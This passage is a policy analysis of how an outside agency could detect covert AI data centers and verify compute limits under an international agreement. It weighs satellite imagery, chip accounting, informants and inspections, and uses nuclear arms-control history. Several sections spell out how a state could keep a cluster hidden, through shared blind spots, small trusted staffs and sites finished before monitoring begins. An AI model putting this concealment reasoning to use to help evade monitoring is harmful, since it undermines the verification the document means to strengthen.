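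The archives had limits as well. Images from 2004 and 2005 already showed tunnel entrances, but nobody could tell from them what the tunnels were for. Brannan thought they probably had nothing to do with enrichment yet. Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* reports that the IAEA found work at the site had begun between 2002 and 2004. The tunnels' original purpose became known only after Iran's nuclear archive was seized in 2018. They had been part of a secret project called Al Ghadir. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Summary of Report The Fordow Enrichment Plant aka Al Ghadir* says Western intelligence had apparently not known about the project.

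Sentinel-2 has imaged most of the world's land since 2015, so an agency that starts monitoring late can still look up when a large building appeared. But it can't find out later what happened inside an existing factory or on the seabed, so it should start collecting sharp images, shipyard records and cable-ship tracks while governments are still negotiating. The one or two years that MIRI allows for an agreement to come into effect are nearly long enough to build a data center.

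Koopmanschap and Barten also think the most important sites are those that already exist when an agreement begins. They argue that if inspectors track every new chip from the factory, hidden sites can't get more chips, so the search for those sites has to succeed only once. Without the cooperation that tracking requires, new chips could keep reaching hidden sites, and the search would have to continue indefinitely.

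### Could 10,000 to 100,000 chips stay hidden?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they say hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They list active concealment as needing more research.

Epoch AI is more optimistic about detecting large sites. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says the massive chillers that keep chips from overheating are hard to hide. This is true of the sites in its survey, but their owners had no reason to hide them and often announced them.

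The most optimistic estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has proposed a US-Chinese deal called Plan A. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in giant data centers that are hard to hide, and the governments could use customer records to find the rest. But the plan gives auditors and inspectors from both countries access to the supply chain, so the estimate does not apply to an agency working alone.

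If the world has about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, accounting for 98.5 percent of them would still leave 750,000 missing, enough for seven sites of 100,000 each. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* gives a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before allowing for the chance of detection.

The optimists and pessimists therefore disagree less than they seem to, because analysts can expect to find nearly all the world's chips and still miss a cluster of 100,000, which is only 0.2 percent of them. Nobody seems to have published a test in which analysts searched for a large data center that its owner had really tried to hide.

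Pessimists about detection have the stronger case for sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size gives off 10 to 15 MW of heat, which is close to the least that satellites can detect even without concealment, and many factories release as much. To hide a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents, a state would have to disguise ten times as much heat, obtain the chips without leaving a gap in chip records, and keep hundreds of builders and technicians quiet. It might manage this for the year or so that a large training run takes, especially if it finished the site before monitoring began.

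## Combining the evidence and judging compliance

A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips might well escape any one of the methods described so far, but it has to escape all of them. Suppose a state has put such a cluster in an old factory. Over a year, a monitoring agency has a 50 percent chance of noticing that the chips are missing from its accounts, a 40 percent chance of spotting the site in satellite images, and a 30 percent chance of hearing about it from an insider. These figures are only illustrative. If the three methods fail independently of one another, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

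**1 − (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7) = 1 − 0.21 = 79 percent**

### Shared blind spots and the time available

In practice, the methods often fail together. If the state made the chips itself, finished the site before monitoring began and staffed it with a few trusted people, all three methods would probably miss it. The table shows what happens if some share of hidden sites is out of reach of every method. The calculations keep each method's average success over a year at 50, 40 or 30 percent and assume the same chance of discovery every month.

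| Hidden sites that no method can detect | Found within 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 percent | 54 percent | 79 percent | 96 percent |
| 20 percent | 33 percent | 53 percent | 71 percent | 79 percent |
| 40 percent | 36 percent | 50 percent | 58 percent | 60 percent |

A training run of 90 days has about a two-thirds chance of finishing before anyone notices, regardless of the size of the blind spot. If the agency also watched the site during two years of construction, its chance of discovery would be about 97 percent with no blind spot. But with a blind spot of 40 percent, that chance could not exceed 60 percent, however long the agency watched.

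Discovery here means only the first suspicion. The CIA took about three more years to become confident about Fordow.

Nuclear monitoring provides a rough standard. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites an IAEA target of about 90 percent detection for significant diversions of nuclear material, and infers that about 10 percent of undeclared enrichment would go undetected. That inference is optimistic, because detecting a diversion from a known stock is easier than finding an unknown plant. Raising the chance of detection from 79 to 90 percent would require a fourth independent method with a 52 percent chance of success.

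If an agency's methods can't detect 20 percent of hidden sites, adding methods with the same blind spot can't raise the detection rate to 90 percent. The agency should therefore choose a next method that can detect the sites the others miss. Teague and colleagues recommend this approach for underwater data centers.

### From a suspicious building to a finding

The agency also has to decide whether a particular building really is a hidden data center. It can multiply the odds by the discriminating power of each clue, the ratio introduced earlier for purchases:

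**odds after = odds before × ratio for clue 1 × ratio for clue 2 × ratio for clue 3**

Suppose the agency starts with a 1 percent chance that a building is a hidden AI site, or odds of 1 to 99. Satellite images show too much cooling for the building's size, which is 10 times as likely if it is a hidden AI site than if it is not. An order for network switches is 5 times as likely, and an engineer's report is 20 times as likely. Multiplying the starting odds by all three numbers gives 1,000 to 99, or a 91 percent chance.

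But a secret weather or code-breaking computer would also need the cooling and the switches. If the switches add no evidence beyond the cooling, the odds are 200 to 99, a probability of 67 percent. That would justify more surveillance or a private question to the other government, but hardly a public accusation.

Reports from people can overlap in the same way. Two governments may each present an insider's account as their own discovery when both got it from the same person, so analysts need to know each report's original source.

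### Published estimates of a covert project

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the chance that an agency without access would catch a covert AI project. Koopmanschap and Barten say it is hard to estimate from public information what intelligence agencies can achieve with all methods together. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on AI research, including a group for covert projects, but it ranks them by an informal assessment of costs and benefits.

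The AI Futures Project comes closest, although it estimates how much a state could hide rather than how likely the state is to be caught. It estimates that China could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (80 percent interval) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before a deal and carries out the diversion competently, and that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently.

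If the world has about 50 million H100-equivalents, the interval corresponds to 50,000 to 700,000 of them. At 40 percent utilization, a hidden project could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 19 months with the smaller number or six weeks with the larger.

The group is nevertheless fairly relaxed about such a project. According to Astral Codex Ten, it calculates that hidden chips would take more than a decade to give their owner a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox summarize the same reasoning, that a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

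If that is right, even weak monitoring would probably be enough. An agency with a 20 percent chance each year of discovering a hidden project has an 89 percent chance over ten years, but only a 5 percent chance over a three-month training run. However, the argument depends on inspectors keeping new chips out of the hidden project, and it concerns only who is ahead. If a model above some limit is dangerous in itself, it remains dangerous even when others have better ones.

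### Tracking chips or searching for sites

Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking AI chips from the factory rather than relying on finding secret data centers, because the sites of concern may be too small to detect. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and the computing that chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. After three years, the same computing would need about 1.5 MW. This is their best argument, and it fits the poor results of satellite searches for sites below 10 MW.

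They also argue that chips are closer to what an AI agreement regulates. They cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of data center power went to non-AI work, and note that some data centers run classified government networks, which states would be reluctant to open to inspectors. The percentage has probably fallen since then, and the objection about inspectors doesn't apply to an outside agency, which has none to send. But non-AI data centers still cause false alarms in satellite searches.

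Finally, Scher and Thiergart argue that monitors could cover the supply of chips because fewer than 20 fabs make them. This is convincing if monitors can enter the fabs. From outside, tracking a rival's own chips depends on chip accounting, and estimates of China's total at the end of 2025 differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for 260 clusters of 5,000 each. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centers, but say that a focus on data centers may be enough where nobody is trying very hard to cheat.

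Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping violations at monitored sites, making sure that new chips go to those sites, and finding chips that are already elsewhere. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute limit falls, because smaller sites are harder to find. A lower limit does not by itself make a monitor lose track of a known chip.

The two papers are compatible. A tracking system that starts today can't find chips that left the factory last year, so even Scher and Thiergart's approach needs an initial inventory, which would omit any hidden chips.

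But Koopmanschap and Barten assume that governments have the other two tasks under control, with inspectors on site and the power to halt production at a fab. An agency without access has neither the inspectors nor that power. Its attempts to track new chips have already partly failed, as the smuggling estimates show, so the search for hidden sites may not be the first task to fail.

How much an old hidden stock of chips matters also depends on the purpose of the rule. If the world's stock keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, 100,000 hidden chips fall from 0.2 percent of the total to 0.03 percent in two years. Over the same period, algorithmic progress at a factor of three a year would let those chips do what 900,000 could do at the start. The hidden stock would therefore matter less over time if the rule is meant to stop a project from overtaking its rivals, but more if it is meant to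 keep AI below a fixed level of danger.

### Combining intelligence with cooperation

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could eventually check compliance by itself. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors such as power meters. The others are national intelligence, whistleblower programs and interviews with staff. An agency without access to the data centers has only its own intelligence work and any whistleblowers who manage to reach it.

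Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent, which seems doubtful for the three that depend on people. A small and loyal staff could defeat whistleblower programs, interviews and much of the intelligence work at once. The technical layers would not share that weakness, but Baker and colleagues expect that they could be circumvented until research advances substantially.

Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that unilateral methods can show broadly what a state is doing, such as how much it invests in computing and power. They consider these methods of limited use for checking computations, because other states can't reliably learn the details. They judge that rules on computation in data centers could not be verified today, but could be after five years of serious effort.

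The case for combining methods is strong because they provide different information. Devices can check what declared chips are doing, but they reveal nothing about undeclared buildings. Satellites and informants can look for those buildings, and a declaration provides specific claims that their evidence can contradict.

### What people can reveal

Human sources can provide information that satellites can't, such as the purpose of a training run or the number of chips in a hall. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six include satellites, five protect whistleblowers, four use human intelligence or interviews, and two monitor where AI researchers work.

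The chance of a leak depends heavily on the size of the workforce. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* calls people the leakiest part of any security project. It notes that the Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak and that the FBI checked all of them. Soviet intelligence still had sources inside, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

A hidden data center needs far fewer people. If each employee had a 1 in 1,000 chance of talking in a given year, a project with 2,000 employees would have an 86 percent chance of leaking that year, and one with 200 would have an 18 percent chance. Selecting staff carefully would lower both figures.

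Researchers disagree about how well **whistleblower programs** would work. Scher and Thiergart consider them likely to be effective, since they have strong precedents and can test almost any claim, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. Scepticism is more justified for a secret state project. Scher and Thiergart partly concede this, writing that domestic AI developers are more likely to have whistleblowers than a state evading an agreement.

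**Interviews** can expose contradictions between colleagues' accounts, but they fail if the staff can lie convincingly. Baker and colleagues say better lie detection might help, but warn that governments could abuse it. Without the host state's consent, an agency can question only people who have left the laboratory or travel abroad.

**Tracking specialists** needs no consent, because publications, patents, job changes and conference programmes are often public. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. The same silence would be weaker evidence in AI, where companies already keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons. It would be more suspicious if a group of chip-networking engineers all left their employers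 and stopped publishing, although they may have joined a start-up.

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that human sources will matter more because AI will make technical collection cheap but flood analysts with noise and disinformation. It also warns that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where an officer will carry out a secret operation. That would make informants harder to contact.

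Informants can also lie. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi defector known as Curveball described mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The United States presented his account to the UN Security Council, but the laboratories did not exist, and in 2011 he admitted inventing them. An agency should treat an informant's report as a reason to look for physical evidence, such as a power line where the informant reported one.

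### What modest cooperation adds

Four fairly modest promises would make an outside agency's work much easier.

| Promise | What changes for the agency |
|---|---|
| States declare their large data centers | An unlisted data center is a violation, whatever it computes |
| States do not interfere with monitoring | Camouflage or jamming is a violation in itself |
| States gather their AI chips in a few places | Any large group of chips elsewhere is suspicious |
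| States accept inspections on suspicion | Someone can look inside the doubtful buildings |

Declarations would cover most of the world's AI chips. Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99 percent of relevant computing power is in large data centers that states could declare. The figure comes from advocates of a US-Chinese deal, and the remaining 1 percent would still be about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Even so, a list of declared data centers would reduce false alarms in satellite searches.

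A ban on interference could go further than the 1972 ban, which covered each side's own monitoring systems. Teague and colleagues suggest that states could agree to host underwater microphones where someone might build a data center on the seabed. Such an agreement would remove the risk of being caught placing sensors in another state's waters.

Gathering chips in a few places would probably help most in judging compliance. If nearly all chips must be in listed buildings, an agency that finds a cluster elsewhere doesn't have to prove what the cluster is computing. Koopmanschap and Barten add that the operator of a single facility can cut the power to every chip in it, even if the devices that monitor the chips fail. Gathering the chips would be politically difficult, because a state would have to move chips that its companies, laboratories and perhaps its army already use.

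The value of inspections depends on how many a state will accept. Suppose analysts have ten equally suspicious buildings, one of which is a hidden data center. Three inspections would have a 30 percent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 70 percent chance. If better images cut the list to five buildings, three inspections would have a 60 percent chance. National technical means can therefore partly make up for a small number of inspections.

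### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Washington asked for seven. According to a 2026 article in War on the Rocks, the two countries needed inspections because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake.

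Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and no technical expert had calculated them. Inspections also created opportunities for espionage. The two sides disagreed about other things too, including how inspectors would work. They never agreed on a full ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to check from outside.

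Similarly, an AI agreement might ban only the largest training runs, which need sites that satellites can find, and leave smaller ones unregulated because governments can't agree on inspections.

The article in War on the Rocks also argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Its example is a US-Chinese deal in which both sides declare large training runs in advance. To check the declarations, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and records of how heavily the chips are used. Those data would also show how fast a state can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites serve the military.

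Even narrow reports can reveal more than intended. In the article's example, an analyst could use regular summaries of chip use to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments. A state that hands over data today also has to consider what a rival's future AI systems might find in it.

As a remedy, the article proposes "filterability", meaning that the inspected state can verify what the monitor collects, keeps and passes on, but acknowledges that nobody knows whether this is possible against a determined state. Its argument is based on arms control history and reasoning, since no AI agreement exists to test it.

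Information can be filtered only in channels that both sides have agreed on. A reconnaissance satellite photographs the air defences beside a data center as well as the cooling towers, and the monitored state cannot control what happens to the image. Some governments might accept a narrow, filtered inspection more readily if it reduced their rival's reasons to spy, but an agreement could not guarantee that the spying would stop.

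### Accusations and the protection of sources

An agency may be unable to announce even a firm conclusion. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the United States showed the UN Security Council photographs of Soviet missile sites taken by U-2 aircraft. Doing so revealed little about its intelligence methods, because the Soviet Union had shot down a U-2 in 1960 and knew what the aircraft did.

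An accusation based on an informant's report can reveal who the informant is. If only 15 people know when a training run began, an accusation that includes the date leaves 15 suspects. An intercepted message can be just as sensitive, because the other state may change its encryption once it learns that someone can read its messages.

Other governments may also want proof before they act. Baker and colleagues say one drawback of national intelligence is that third parties find it hard to verify, and the false claims about Iraq have made many governments wary of such intelligence.

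The agency can look for evidence it is allowed to publish, such as a commercial satellite image of the same building, but a 90-day training run could end before that evidence is ready. The agency could also pass the location to an international body, as the United States did with Natanz, but no such body exists for AI.

A right to inspect on suspicion would help if the requesting state doesn't have to give its reasons. Inspectors could then collect evidence that everyone is allowed to see. But if the state asks to inspect exactly the right building, the other government will know that somebody has informed on it. To protect the informant, the agency could ask to see a few innocent buildings as well, which would be much easier with seven inspections a year than with three.
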